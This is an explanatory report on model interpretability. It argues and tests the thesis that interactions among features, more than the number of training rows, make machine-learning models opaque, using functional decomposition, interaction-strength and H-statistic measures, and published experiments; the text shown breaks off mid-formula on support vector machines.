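# Model complexity as interacting variables, and why it makes models opaque more than dataset size does

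## Two meanings of complexity: interacting variables and rows of data

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function that computes an output from facts about a case. For example, it may use an applicant's income, age and debts to compute the probability that the applicant will repay a loan. A learning algorithm, rather than a programmer, sets the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the function. It compares the model's outputs with the recorded outcomes of past cases and adjusts the parameters until the two match well. Such a model can predict well even if the people responsible for it can't explain why it turned down a particular applicant. Engineers, lawyers and philosophers call such a model opaque, and they often attribute this to its complexity.

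A model can be called complex because many variables interact in it, so that the effect of one variable on the output depends on the values of the others. It can also be called complex because it learned from a very large number of examples. Large systems usually have both properties, so the two are easy to confuse. The difference matters to anyone who has to inspect a model, explain its decisions or check it before use, because a remedy aimed at the wrong property may reduce accuracy without making the model easier to understand. One plausible thesis is that interactions between variables make models opaque, and that the number of examples does so much less or not at all. This thesis has no general proof, and its terms need to be defined before anyone can test it.

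### Features, rows and interactions

A feature is an input variable of a model, such as income or one word of a text. The sample count, n, is the number of examples the model learned from. In a spreadsheet, the features are the columns and the examples are the rows. If a bank records eight facts about each of a million past borrowers, its dataset has eight features and an n of one million.

Two features interact when the effect of one on the output depends on the value of the other. *Feature Interaction*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's online textbook on interpretable machine learning, gives the example of a model that predicts house prices from size and location. Without an interaction, a big house costs 100,000 more than a small one in either location. With an interaction, the difference is 100,000 in a bad location and 200,000 in a good one, so no single number describes the effect of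 size on price.

The same thing in algebra, with two features that can each be 0 or 1, looks like this:

f = 10 + 4x₁ + 2x₂ + 6x₁x₂

| | x₂ = 0 | x₂ = 1 | Effect of raising x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **x₁ = 0** | 10 | 12 | +2 |
| **x₁ = 1** | 14 | 22 | +8 |
| **Effect of raising x₁** | +4 | +10 | |

Raising x₁ adds 4 when x₂ is 0 and 10 when x₂ is 1. The difference of 6 is the coefficient of the product term. Without that term, the bottom right cell would be 16, and raising x₁ would add 4 in both columns.

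A main effect is the part of a feature's influence that does not depend on the other features. When features interact, isolating that part requires a convention. If we measure from the point where both features are 0, x₁ contributes 4 and the product term supplies the remaining 6. If we average over the two values of x₂ in equal proportions, x₁ contributes 7. Both methods correctly describe the same four outputs, and the averaged version is the usual starting point for measuring how much of a model's output variance comes from interactions.

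The order of an interaction is the number of features one must consider together to describe it. An interaction between size and location has order two. If the premium on big houses in good locations applied only to houses with a garden, the order would be three. A high-order interaction can be undetectable when fewer features are considered together. For example, suppose a model takes the states of three switches as input and outputs 1 when an odd number of them are on. On average, no single switch or pair of switches affects the output, but all three together determine it completely.

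Any model can be written out by order, in what statisticians call a functional decomposition:

f(x) = constant + (one term per feature) + (one term per pair) + (one term per triple) + …

An additive model has no terms that involve more than one feature. It need not be linear, since a curve for age plus a curve for income is still additive. Whether a model is additive depends on the scale of its output. Logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, adds up its features on the scale of log-odds and then converts the sum into a probability. Suppose the log-odds start at −4 and each of two warning signs adds 2. One sign raises the probability from about 2% to 12%, and the other then raises it from 12% to 50%. The signs therefore interact on the probability scale, even though they make equal and separate contributions to the log-odds. From here on, "additive" means additive on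 the model's own output scale.

Interaction also differs from correlation, although the two are sometimes confused. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approaches* (2021), a survey of the field, defines feature interaction as "the correlation among features". This is a mistake, because correlation is about how features vary together across the rows of data, while interaction is about how the model's function uses them together. In the table above, x₁ and x₂ could be independent in the population and the 6 would still be there. Conversely, income and house size may be correlated among a bank's customers even though an additive model gives each a separate term.

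### Counting what there is to read

The number of possible interactions depends only on the number of features, p. These features form p(p − 1)/2 pairs and 2ᵖ subsets of all sizes. Each subset can have its own term in the decomposition, and the empty subset's term is the constant.

| Features | Pairs | Triples | All subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 28 | 56 | 256 |
| 10 | 45 | 120 | 1,024 |
| 30 | 435 | 4,060 | 1,073,741,824 |

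Tripling the number of features from 10 to 30 multiplies the number of pairs by almost ten and the number of subsets by about a million, regardless of the number of rows, n. These counts are upper limits. A trained model may use only a few of the possible terms, and its design may rule out most of them. For example, a path with three splits in a decision tree can combine at most three features. The amount of interaction in a given model therefore has to be measured.

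A linear model with eight features has nine numbers to read, one coefficient for each feature and a constant. This is true whether a bank fits it to a thousand borrowers or a hundred million. The larger sample makes the estimates more precise but leaves the reader with the same nine numbers to interpret. If the bank keeps the thousand borrowers but lets every pair of features interact, the formula gains 28 product terms, for a total of 37 numbers. The coefficient on income then no longer gives the effect of income, because that effect varies with the values of the other seven features. With interactions of every order among eight yes-or-no features, the count reaches 256.

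The example favours the thesis, but some models store their rows of data. A nearest-neighbour model computes each output from the most similar stored cases, so anyone inspecting the model has to look at the rows too, and a larger dataset means more rows to inspect.

### Capacity, which is something else again

Much of the statistical literature uses "complexity" to mean capacity, which is how flexibly a class of models can fit data. Capacity is distinct from both the number of interacting variables and the number of rows. *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?* (Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2025) observes that scientists who prefer simple models have been following two different principles under one name. Parsimony by constraints favours a model that could fit few different patterns of data. The hypothesis that an untested drug has no effect is parsimonious in this sense because almost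 any result would refute it, whereas the hypothesis that the drug may have any effect of any size is not. Parsimony by components favours a model with few meaningful parts, such as variables, causes or mechanisms. A theory that derives all human languages from a small set of grammatical rules is parsimonious in this second sense.

People usually judge a model's capacity against n, the number of rows of data constraining it. A polynomial of degree twenty has 21 coefficients and can pass exactly through any 21 points with different x-values, so fifteen rows cannot constrain it, but fifteen thousand can. When statisticians complain that a model is too complex, they often mean that it is too flexible for the number of rows available. More rows fix that problem, so this usage gives no reason to think that a large dataset makes a model complex.

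The two principles often agree. As Dubova and colleagues point out, adding input variables to a multiple regression adds components and also widens the range of patterns the regression can fit. The principles agree less well when the components cannot be adjusted. Quantum electrodynamics, for example, has many components because it posits many theoretical entities, but it is inflexible because it makes extremely precise predictions.

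Ordinary curve fitting provides examples of the opposite case. An illustration in the same article shows polynomials of degree one, three, twenty and one thousand, all fitted to data from a degree-three curve. The degree-three and degree-one-thousand fits both predict well, an example of what researchers call double descent, in which prediction error rises and then falls again as the number of parameters grows. The largest polynomial has 1,001 coefficients, and no one could make sense of them by reading down the list. But it has only one input variable, so there can be no interactions between features, and a single graph can show the whole relationship between input and output. The model is therefore as simple as possible in terms of interacting variables, despite its enormous capacity.

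Dubova and colleagues judge interpretability by a model's components, which gives the thesis some support, but they deny that a model with few components is always understandable. A nonlinear function with a single parameter can trace anything from a straight line to the outline of an elephant, and the value of that parameter then means nothing to a reader. Networks of only two neurons behave in enough different ways that researchers have studied them intensively. In the other direction, they cite a computational model of working memory with thousands of neurons, which is hard to follow neuron by neuron but makes sense in terms of brain areas. They also admit that it is often unclear whether to count nodes, root causes or variables as components, which is a problem for any thesis about the number of interacting variables. In a loan model the feature is the natural unit, because the bank chose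 the columns and knows what each one means, but where no one chose the units, the count depends on the level of description.

### Opacity, and the thesis about its source

Opacity also has two meanings. A model is inference-opaque when experts cannot tell, on inspection, why it gives this output for this input, and training-opaque when they cannot tell, on inspection, how the training data produced its parameters. A refused applicant who asks what counted against her is asking about inference, while an auditor who asks why the coefficient on debt came out at −0.8 and not −0.5 is asking about training. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, allows for this distinction when she remarks that a machine-learning system contains at least two algorithms, the one that guides the learning and the one that results from it. Someone can know either without knowing the other. The nine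 numbers of a linear model may be legible even if the bank has lost all record of how it arrived at them.

The thesis is mainly about opacity at inference. Extending it to training would be rash, because understanding training requires tracing the rows of data.

Its closest early source is the sociologist Jenna Burrell's article *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), which distinguishes three forms of opacity. The first is deliberate secrecy by companies or states. The second is technical illiteracy, since most people cannot read code. The third arises from the characteristics of machine-learning algorithms and the scale at which they are useful, and it would persist even for a skilled reader with full access. Burrell writes that datasets may be very large "but possible to comprehend", and that code may be clearly written, but that complexity arises from how the two interact when the algorithm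 runs. She also traces this opacity to a mismatch between optimisation in high dimensions (over a great many variables at once) and human-scale reasoning.

Burrell's point is close to this report's thesis but not identical to it. She separates a dataset's size from its intelligibility and suggests that the number of variables is a better guide to intelligibility. However, her sentence describes an interplay between data and code, and she does not single out interactions between features as the only thing that matters.

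Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, adopt her taxonomy. They call a model inscrutable when its rules are so "complex, numerous, and interdependent" that people cannot practically inspect them, and they judge understanding by whether a person can mentally work out the model's outputs from its inputs. One property that can prevent this is dimensionality, the number of variables in the model. More variables mean more interactions to keep in mind, which makes it harder to predict what the model will do with a new case. On their account, interactions are a major cause of inscrutability but not the only one, because even a single feature can cause trouble if its relationship to the output is nonlinear, rises and falls haphazardly, or jumps without warning.

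Other sources also describe complexity without counting rows of data. *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety* (2019) defines the "non-complexity" of an interpretable model as having few features, few feature interactions and a simple mapping from input to output. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approaches* lists the usual measures of model size as the number of decision rules, the depth of a tree and the number of non-zero coefficients. This agreement is suggestive, but it concerns only what to call complex. It does not show that readers would cope well with a model that has few interactions but was built from a very large number of rows.

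*Decision trees compensate for model misspecification* (2023) makes the boldest claim: "The main obstacle to interpretability is interaction." If a model has no interactions, a separate graph for each feature shows exactly how that feature affects the output. A reader may be unable to add up all the graphs mentally, but the graphs are accurate and complete. The paper's typical tree-based model, with 100 trees of depth three, has at most 700 splits and would fit on paper in full, yet analysts still fall back on after-the-fact explanation methods for a limited sense of how it works. This is a good argument about what a reader can see in principle, but the paper treats it as a premise and does not test it on human readers. The paper's own scenarios concern why deeper trees predict better.

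Interactions may not be the main cause of opacity, because the number of features probably also makes a model harder to interpret on its own. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) warns that even a linear model may be hard to interpret "when many features and interactions are involved". Ten thousand separate coefficients are hard to take in even if no two features interact.

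More rows can still lead to more complex models. *Decision trees compensate for model misspecification* also notes that datasets are increasingly large enough, and their signals strong enough, for analysts to model interactions meaningfully, and that models without interactions are then less accurate. A bank with a thousand borrowers may be able to estimate little beyond the nine numbers. With a hundred million borrowers, it can also estimate the 28 pairs and much more, and its competitors will. The thesis therefore has to be about a given model. Once the fitted function is fixed, the number of rows used to fit it doesn't make it any harder to follow from input to output. The thesis would very likely be false as a claim about what people build when they have more data.

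## Measuring how strongly the variables in a trained model interact

An analyst can measure how strongly a trained model's features interact by splitting the model's output into parts that each depend on one feature and parts that depend on combinations of features, then comparing their sizes.

### Splitting a function into separate effects

The standard tool is the functional decomposition, also known as functional ANOVA (short for analysis of variance). In symbols, a model with p features becomes

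f(x) = f₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ) + … + f₁…ₚ(x₁, …, xₚ)

Here f₀ is the constant, each fⱼ is a main effect and each fⱼₖ is the interaction of a pair. The formula alone does not determine the terms, because moving 4x₁ from the main effect of x₁ into a pair term leaves the sum unchanged. Hiabu, Meyer and Wright (2022) point out in *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* that asking how many variables interact at once in a model makes little sense until people have agreed on a rule for assigning parts of the sum to terms.

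The usual rule is hierarchical orthogonality. For any group of features S and any smaller group T inside it, the term for S must satisfy

E[f_S(x_S) · g(x_T)] = 0 for every function g

In a loan model, the pair term for income and debt must therefore exclude anything that a curve for income or debt alone could capture. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) traces this requirement to work from the 1990s. Under mild assumptions about the distribution of the features, exactly one decomposition satisfies it.

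When the features are independent, the terms can be computed from averages. The constant is the mean output. A main effect is the average output at each value of a feature, minus that mean. A pair term is the average output at each pair of values, minus the constant and the two main effects, and terms for three or more features follow the same pattern. Independence also makes the terms uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of the output. Interaction strength is the share of that variance that the main effects do not account for.

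Take the earlier function f = 10 + 4x₁ + 2x₂ + 6x₁x₂, and suppose each feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of the other. The mean output is 14.5. The average is 11 when x₁ is 0 and 18 when x₁ is 1, so the main effect of x₁ is −3.5 or +3.5. For x₂ the averages are 12 and 17. If we write z for x − ½, the function becomes

f = 14.5 + 7z₁ + 5z₂ + 6z₁z₂

| Term | Values | Variance | Share of total |
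|---|---|---|---|
| 7z₁ | ±3.5 | 12.25 | 59% |
| 5z₂ | ±2.5 | 6.25 | 30% |
| 6z₁z₂ | ±1.5 | 2.25 | 11% |

The interaction strength is about 11%. The product has a larger coefficient than either x₁ or x₂ in the original formula, but the main effects account for most of its contribution.

Suppose a function equals 1 when exactly one of x₁ and x₂ is 1, and 0 otherwise. Fixing either variable alone leaves the average output at ½, so both main effects are zero and the interaction strength is 100%. But the rule is short and simple, so a high interaction strength does not by itself make a function hard to understand.

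These percentages depend on the population as well as the function. If the features are still independent but each equals 1 in 90% of cases, the interaction strength of the exactly-one rule falls from 100% to 22%, and that of f falls from 11% to 2%. Most cases now have both features at 1, and main effects can fit those cases closely by fitting rarer combinations less well. A low percentage therefore means that main effects describe the model well on average, but they may still be badly wrong about an applicant with an unusual combination of features.

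### Three numbers for any model

*Quantifying Model Complexity via Functional Decomposition for Better Post-Hoc Interpretability* (Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl, 2019) introduces three measures that require only running a model on chosen inputs, so an analyst can compare models of quite different types.

One measure is the number of features the model uses. For each feature, the procedure samples some rows, replaces the feature's value in each with one from another row, and checks whether any prediction changes. If any does, the feature counts as used. Molnar and colleagues tested this on models whose true count they knew. With 500 sampled rows per feature, the procedure gave the right count for every decision tree. With ten rows, it was off by 0.28 features on average.

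Their interaction strength compares the model's predictions with the sum of its main effects:

IAS = Σ (prediction − sum of main effects)² / Σ (prediction − mean prediction)²

The sum of main effects here includes the constant. IAS is 0 for an additive model, and 0.25 means that the main effects miss a quarter of the variance. The main effects are computed using accumulated local effects. For cases near a given value of a feature, this method changes the feature slightly and averages the changes in prediction, then adds up these averages across the feature's range. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* (2024) notes that the resulting terms satisfy a different condition from hierarchical orthogonality. They are also not chosen to minimise the error in the formula, so IAS can exceed the share of the variance that the best-fitting main effects would miss.

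The remaining measure, main effect complexity, describes the shape of the main effect curves. For each feature, it counts the coefficients needed to reproduce 95% of the main effect's variance with a series of straight segments. A straight line scores 1. The measure then averages these counts over the features, giving more weight to those whose main effects vary more.

Molnar and colleagues applied the measures to seven learning methods on four datasets. The table gives the interaction strengths for six of them. A random forest averages many decision trees, and a kernel support vector machine is a flexible model that compares a new case with stored training cases.

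| Model | Bike rentals (731 rows) | Boston house prices (506) | Superconductivity (2,000) | Abalone (4,177) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Boosted additive model | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Decision tree of depth two | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| Larger decision tree | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Support vector machine | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| Random forest | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

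On the same abalone data, interaction strength ranges from 0 to 0.30 depending on the learning method. The forest's extra interactions did little to reduce error there, since the support vector machine had the same error, 4.6. On the superconductivity data, however, the forest's error was 167, while every additive model had an error of at least 337.

Molnar and colleagues conclude that additive effects seem adequate for the bike rentals, because even the random forest shows little interaction. Their error figures make this doubtful, since the support vector machine had an interaction strength of only 0.04 but an error 21% lower than the boosted additive model's. Differently shaped main effects may explain part of the gap, but a small interaction strength does not prove that interactions are irrelevant to accuracy.

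The depth-two tree shows that a model can have strong interactions and still be easy to read, so the thesis that interactions make models opaque is too simple if it considers only their strength. On the superconductivity data, the tree uses three features and at most three splits, yet its interaction strength is 0.22, nearly as high as the 0.25 of a forest that uses all 81 features. Molnar and colleagues acknowledge that their measures ignore a model's structure, that short trees can score high, and that IAS combines pairs and higher-order interactions in one number. To predict how hard a model is to read, an analyst therefore needs to know how many separate interactions it contains and how many features each involves, as well as their total strength.

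In a further experiment, they searched for models that predict the quality of 4,870 white wines on a scale from 0 to 10, using up to 11 chemical properties. They aimed to minimise prediction error and all three complexity measures at once. The search produced 27 models with different trade-offs between these goals, and their interaction strengths ranged from 0 to 0.71. The most accurate was a set of boosted trees (many trees added together) of depth eight, with an average error of 0.41 points and an interaction strength of 0.64. Boosted trees of depth three had an error of 0.52 and an interaction strength of 0.2. A support vector machine with no measurable interactions had an error of 0.58. All of these models were built from the same wines, so dataset size cannot explain the large differences in interaction strength.

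### Finding which features interact

An interaction strength of 0.64 gives no clue to which features are involved. In *Predictive learning via rule ensembles* (2008), Friedman and Popescu introduced a measure for this, the H-statistic. It relies on partial dependence, which is the model's average output as one feature, or a pair of features, varies while the others keep their observed values. If two features do not interact, their joint partial dependence is the sum of their separate ones, once all three have a mean of zero. H² is the share of the joint variation that this sum fails to capture:

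H²ⱼₖ = Σ [Fⱼₖ − Fⱼ − Fₖ]² / Σ Fⱼₖ²

The sums run over the rows of data. For f = 10 + 4x₁ + 2x₂ + 6x₁x₂, with independent inputs that are equally likely to be 0 or 1, H² is 2.25/20.75, or 0.11. This equals the interaction strength because the model has only these two variables. Some analysts report H itself, which is 0.33 here and makes the interaction look stronger.

Friedman and Popescu recommend starting with single features and working up to pairs and triples. The analyst first uses a version of the statistic that tests whether a feature interacts with any others, and drops the features that do not. Pairwise statistics then show which features each remaining one interacts with. If a feature interacts with two or more others, a three-way statistic measures what remains after subtracting everything that single features and pairs explain. This sequence avoids testing every possible triple,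 and there are 161,700 of them for 100 features.

Analysts who skip the initial screen and begin with pairs can miss interactions. If the three switches in the earlier example are fair and independent, every pair has a flat partial dependence, so the pairwise statistic is zero divided by zero. The initial screen detects the interaction because each switch gives H² = 1 against the other two together.

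An analyst has to examine the whole function to find interactions, because the model's structure can show features together, for example in a branch of a tree, when they don't interact. Friedman and Popescu warn that rules involving the same features can offset one another. A tree that splits on x₁ and then on x₂ in both branches is additive if the second split changes the output by the same amount on each side.

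The statistic is also noisy. Even if the real process has no interactions, a model trained on a finite sample will usually contain some, so H will be above zero. To estimate how large H would be by chance, Friedman and Popescu fit an additive model to the data and generate artificial datasets by adding shuffled errors to its predictions. They then train the full model on each artificial dataset and recompute H. Only the excess over the average of these values counts as evidence of an interaction in the real process.

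Friedman and Popescu tried the procedure on 5,000 artificial rows with 100 features, of which only eight affected the outcome. Three of the eight acted through a three-way product, two through a pairwise interaction, and three separately. The procedure recovered exactly this structure from a fitted model with 351 terms. They note that real data seldom have such sharp distinctions. On house prices in 506 Boston neighbourhoods, they found strong evidence that five of 13 features interact. The number of rooms, for instance, interacts with air pollution and with the pupil–teacher ratio. They examined two of the five features more closely and found no three-way interactions involving either.

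*A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure* (2018) reports a less reassuring test of H on a standard artificial problem with ten features, in which x₁ and x₂ truly interact and five features do nothing. The pairs with the highest H were x₈ with x₉ and x₇ with x₁₀, all irrelevant features, and the true pair did not stand out. This is probably because H divides by the pair's joint variation. An irrelevant pair barely changes the prediction, so a tiny accidental fluctuation can make up most of that variation. Friedman and Popescu suggest testing only features that matter to the model and, when the analyst wants only influential interactions, dividing by the variance of the whole prediction. Either would guard against this problem.

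Even an accurate H-statistic measures only the strength of an interaction, not its form. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* notes that interactions can take many forms, from a simple product to an irregular surface, and that identifying the form is a separate, harder task.

### Correlated features

The calculations so far have mostly assumed independent features, which are rare in practice. In the earlier example, f = 10 + 4x₁ + 2x₂ + 6x₁x₂, each feature was equally likely to be 0 or 1. If that stays true but the two features now agree in 90% of cases, the interaction term that satisfies hierarchical orthogonality is +0.3 when they agree and −2.7 when they differ. Its variance is 0.81 out of a total of 33.31, so interaction strength falls from 11% to 2.4%. If the features always agree, only the outputs 10 and 22 occur. The additive formula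 10 + 12x₁ reproduces both, so the measured interaction disappears even though the model's code still contains the product x₁x₂.

Correlation between variables can also produce interactions in a model that the real process lacks. Suppose the outcome depends on a curve in x₁ alone, and x₂ is nearly a copy of x₁. A learning algorithm can approximate the curve almost as well with a product of x₁ and x₂ as with x₁ alone. Friedman and Popescu call such interactions spurious and note that even a highly accurate model may contain them. To reduce them, they make the tree-building algorithm favor variables it has already used on the same branch. Someone explaining the model's decisions still has to account for any spurious interactions that remain, because the model computes them even though the real process lacks them.

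When features are correlated, the analyst must also choose a distribution to average over. Langbein, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Decomposition and Shapley Interactions for Interpreting Survival Models*, distinguish two options. A marginal decomposition averages over the other features as if they were unrelated to the one under study, while a conditional decomposition averages only over the values that tend to occur with it. Suppose a loan model uses income but not postcode, and the two are correlated. The marginal effect of postcode is then zero, but its conditional effect is not, because postcode carries information about income. Langbein and colleagues prove a version of this for models of survival times.

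The marginal version seems preferable for learning what the function does, since it never attributes an effect to a feature that the model ignores. But it evaluates the model on combinations of feature values that may never occur. Asashiba, Kozuma and Iwasawa (2025), in *midr*, illustrate this with 50 small neural networks trained on 200 rows with two nearly identical features. The networks' predictions stayed close to the true function where there were data, but could depart from it elsewhere. Partial dependence averages over both regions, so its main effects drifted away from the true ones. Accumulated local effects recovered the true curves well, as did maximum interpretation decomposition, which fits main effects and interactions directly to the model's predictions on the available rows.

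### The scale of the output

Interaction strength also depends on the scale of the model's output. If a price is the product of floor area and a rate per square metre, the two features interact, but the logarithm of the price is the sum of their logarithms, so it has no interaction. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) shows this with 1,000 simulated rows in which the outcome is an exponential of x₁ + x₂ plus noise. The product term is significant in a regression on the outcome itself, but in a regression on the outcome's logarithm its coefficient is −0.018, which is indistinguishable from zero.

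Effects on probabilities can be measured on several reasonable scales, and whether two variables interact can depend on the scale, as *The Differential Geometry of Homogeneity Spaces Across Effect Scales* (2015) explains. Suppose a disease affects 10% of people with neither of two risk factors and 20% of people with exactly one of them, whichever it is. With no interaction, the disease should affect 30% of people with both factors if risks add, 40% if risks multiply, and 36% if odds multiply. An observed rate of 36% would therefore count as an interaction on the first two scales but not on the third.

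The same problem is unavoidable in machine learning because logistic regression is additive in log-odds but not in probabilities. *Evaluating individualized treatment effect predictions* (2022) shows this for the effects of medical treatments. In the earlier example of two warning signs, if each sign is present in half of all cases, independently of the other, the interaction strength is 0% in log-odds and about 14% in probability. Langbein and colleagues prove a similar result for the Cox model, a standard model of survival times. In its usual form, the model is additive in the logarithm of the risk at each moment, but its survival probabilities contain interactions.

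Changing the scale of the outcome can remove only some interactions. *Interpretation of interaction* (2007) calls an interaction removable if some transformation of the outcome makes the effects additive. The one in f = 10 + 4x₁ + 2x₂ + 6x₁x₂ is removable, since relabelling the outputs 10, 12, 14 and 22 as 0, 1, 2 and 3 leaves a function in which x₁ adds 2 and x₂ adds 1. The interaction in the exactly-one rule is not removable, because raising x₁ increases the output when x₂ is 0 and decreases it when x₂ is 1, and no rescaling that preserves the order of the outputs can make those two effects equal. For the same reason, no such rescaling can remove the interaction when a treatment helps men on average and harms women.

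The distinction matters for the thesis because removable interactions can be easy to understand. A reader of the logistic model needs to add up the log-odds and then look up the result on a curve that is the same for every case, so the 14% exaggerates how hard the model is to understand. But the transformation has to be one that people can use. *Interpretation of interaction* warns against achieving additivity on a scale that is very hard to interpret, and the relabelling above has no obvious meaning outside the example.

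### What analysts can now compute

Because a full decomposition has 2ᵖ terms, analysts either stop at a low order or use some special structure. Hiabu and colleagues use the structure of boosted trees. If one tree uses features 1 and 2 and another uses features 3, 4 and 5, no interaction can combine features from both trees. The exact calculation then needs ten averages instead of 31. The saving depends on the trees being shallow. Hiabu and colleagues consider the complete calculation infeasible for a high-dimensional model that does not break down into small pieces.

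Maximum interpretation decomposition includes terms only up to a chosen order, usually pairs, so it does not represent the model completely. It finds the terms that best approximate the model's predictions and reports the share of variance they leave unexplained. If the analyst allows only main effects, that share is the model's interaction strength. Asashiba and colleagues tested the method on a neural network trained on the ten-feature problem where the H-statistic had picked out irrelevant pairs. Ten main effects and 45 pairs left 0.1% of the variance unexplained on the training rows and 0.5% on new rows. The researchers recommend checking new rows because the decomposition can itself overfit.

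Their timings also show that computation time grows much faster with the number of features than with the number of rows. With two features, decomposing a model on 10,000 rows took 0.29 seconds, and ten times as many rows took about 8.5 times as long. With 10,000 rows, going from two features to 16 multiplied the time by about 170, to 50 seconds. Sixteen features form 120 pairs, and every pair needs its own set of coefficients. Faster algorithms cut the 50 seconds to about 18, but the number of coefficients stayed the same.

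An exact solution now exists for categorical features. *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula that holds for any pattern of dependence between the features. The analyst finds the terms by solving a system of linear equations with one unknown for each possible combination of categories. This is practical up to roughly 10,000 combinations. A model with 1,728 combinations took half a second, and one with 12,960 took 54 seconds.

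Beyond that size, their method works with the combinations that occur in the data and builds up from the simplest terms. Main effects alone take seconds, and the results show how much models differ:

| Task | Features | Distinct rows | Share of the model's variance from main effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying mushrooms | 22 | 8,124 | about 100% |
| Connect-4 positions | 42 | 67,000 | 45% |
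| Dota 2 matches | 113 | 102,000 | 36% |
| Classifying poker hands | 10 | 25,000 | 0.3% |

The poker model has the fewest features, and its output comes almost entirely from interactions, which makes sense because a single card gives little information about whether a hand contains a pair or a straight. The mushroom model has more than twice as many features and is completely additive on the observed data. The tasks and models differ too much for a controlled comparison, but the table shows that an analyst cannot infer interaction strength from the number of features or rows in a dataset.

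The method also has a limitation that more computing power would not remove. When the data contain only some of the possible combinations of features, several decompositions can fit equally well. Suppose no one in the data has both x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1. The remaining outputs of f = 10 + 4x₁ + 2x₂ + 6x₁x₂ are 10, 12 and 14, and the additive formula 10 + 4x₁ + 2x₂ reproduces them exactly. Ferrere and colleagues would choose this formula because it is the simplest, but it would be wrong by 6 for anyone who has both features. The mushroom model's 22 features allow about 10¹⁴ combinations, of which the data contain 8,124, so its apparent additivity is weak evidence of how it would treat the rest.

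For continuous features, *Generalized Functional ANOVA* gives explicit building blocks from which every term of the decomposition can be derived. The theorem requires the features to lie in a bounded range and every combination of values in that range to be possible, so it excludes data in which one feature determines another. Ferrere and colleagues tried a simple version on six datasets with 8 to 81 features, using neural networks, boosted trees and two kinds of model designed to be largely or wholly additive. Main effects and pairwise interactions together accounted for more than 80% of the variance in every model's predictions. On the census income dataset, which has 14 features, main effects alone accounted for 94% of the variance in the neural network's predictions and 91% in the boosted trees' predictions.

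The remainder includes estimation error as well as interaction. A neural additive model of California house prices, one of the models tested, has no interactions by design, yet the method recovered only 94% of its variance from main effects. The missing 6% must come from estimation errors, and Ferrere and colleagues say they do not yet have a statistical theory of how large such errors can be. If main effects recover 94% of another model's variance, its true interaction strength could therefore be close to zero. For the superconductivity data, main effects recovered 86% of the variance of the boosted trees. A complete decomposition of that 81-feature model would have 2⁸¹ terms, about 2.4 × 10²⁴, so no one can list everything that makes up the other 14%.

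## What the size of the dataset does and does not add

The second half of the thesis is that the number of rows in a dataset does not make a model opaque. This is easy to show for a model of fixed form, doubtful when the learning algorithm builds a bigger model from more rows, and false for some recent models that take the training rows as input for every prediction.

### Models of fixed form

The bank's linear model has nine numbers at any sample size, but more rows can make it easier to explain by making the estimates of those numbers more precise. The standard error of an estimate, which is its typical distance from the value it would settle at with unlimited data, shrinks with the square root of the number of rows. Suppose a thousand borrowers give a coefficient on debt of −0.8 with a standard error of 0.5. The bank can't be confident that debt counts against an applicant. With a hundred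 thousand borrowers and the same coefficient, the standard error would be 0.05, and the sign would no longer be in doubt.

An argument from the philosophy of science extends this to models of any form. Neural networks usually start from random weights, so one network could, by an extremely unlikely coincidence, start with the same weights that another reached after training on ten million rows. The two would compute the same function, so anyone who finds one unreadable must find the other unreadable too. How a network got its weights, including how many rows it was trained on, therefore makes no difference to its inference-opacity.

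This argument is sound, but it applies only after the function is built. An algorithm may build a different function when given more rows, and some functions contain the rows.

### Models that grow with their data

Decision trees often grow as training data is added, even when the extra size doesn't make them more accurate. *The Effects of Training Set Size on Decision Tree Complexity* (Oates and Jensen, 1997) tested this on 19 datasets with five methods of pruning, the step that cuts back branches to stop a tree from fitting noise. Oates and Jensen built trees from 5% of the training rows, then 10%, and so on up to 100%, and measured each tree's size and its accuracy on rows held back for testing. For each dataset, they found the point at which accuracy came within 1% of what the full training set achieved, then checked whether trees kept growing beyond it.

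With the default pruning method of C4.5, a standard tree-building program, accuracy levelled off early on 16 of the 19 datasets. On all 16, the trees kept growing as rows were added, usually at a nearly constant rate. Oates and Jensen report that trees built at the levelling-off point were on average 38% smaller than trees built from all the rows, and lost less than 0.2% in accuracy. The smaller tree was more accurate on eight of the 16 datasets and less accurate on the other eight.

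Much of this growth comes from a flaw in the pruning methods. They compare many versions of a tree to decide which branches to keep, and the more versions they compare, the better the best one looks by luck alone. Methods that correct for the number of comparisons produce trees with little or no excess structure.

These results count against the thesis as practical advice, since a bank that threw away rows at random would often have ended up with a tree that was easier to read and about as accurate. They count less against it as an explanation of why trees are hard to read, because the difficulty comes from the extra splits. Those splits also need not raise the order of the interactions by much. In an evenly balanced tree with 64 leaves (the end points that give its outputs), every path contains six splits. Doubling the leaves doubles the number of rules to read but adds only one split to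 each path, though an unbalanced tree can grow much deeper.

Extra rows can also make a tree bigger by revealing real structure, as in Catlett's 1991 results, which Oates and Jensen contrast with their own. Catlett reported that trees built from extremely large datasets were both bigger and more accurate than trees built from half the data.

Nearest-neighbour models grow with the dataset because they store every row. With one feature and a million rows, the output can change at hundreds of thousands of points along the feature's range, but a single graph still shows the whole function. With eight features, the model compares cases by a distance that combines all eight, and no graph can show the whole function. The bank can still explain one decision by showing the five past borrowers most similar to the applicant. That explanation is five rows long whether the bank has stored a thousand borrowers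 or a million. Checking that these are the five closest requires searching every row, but a computer does this easily. It is harder to explain why they count as similar, because that depends on how the distance combines the features.

Support vector machines store only some of their rows. Their output has the form

f(x) = b + Σ cᵢ K(xᵢ, x)

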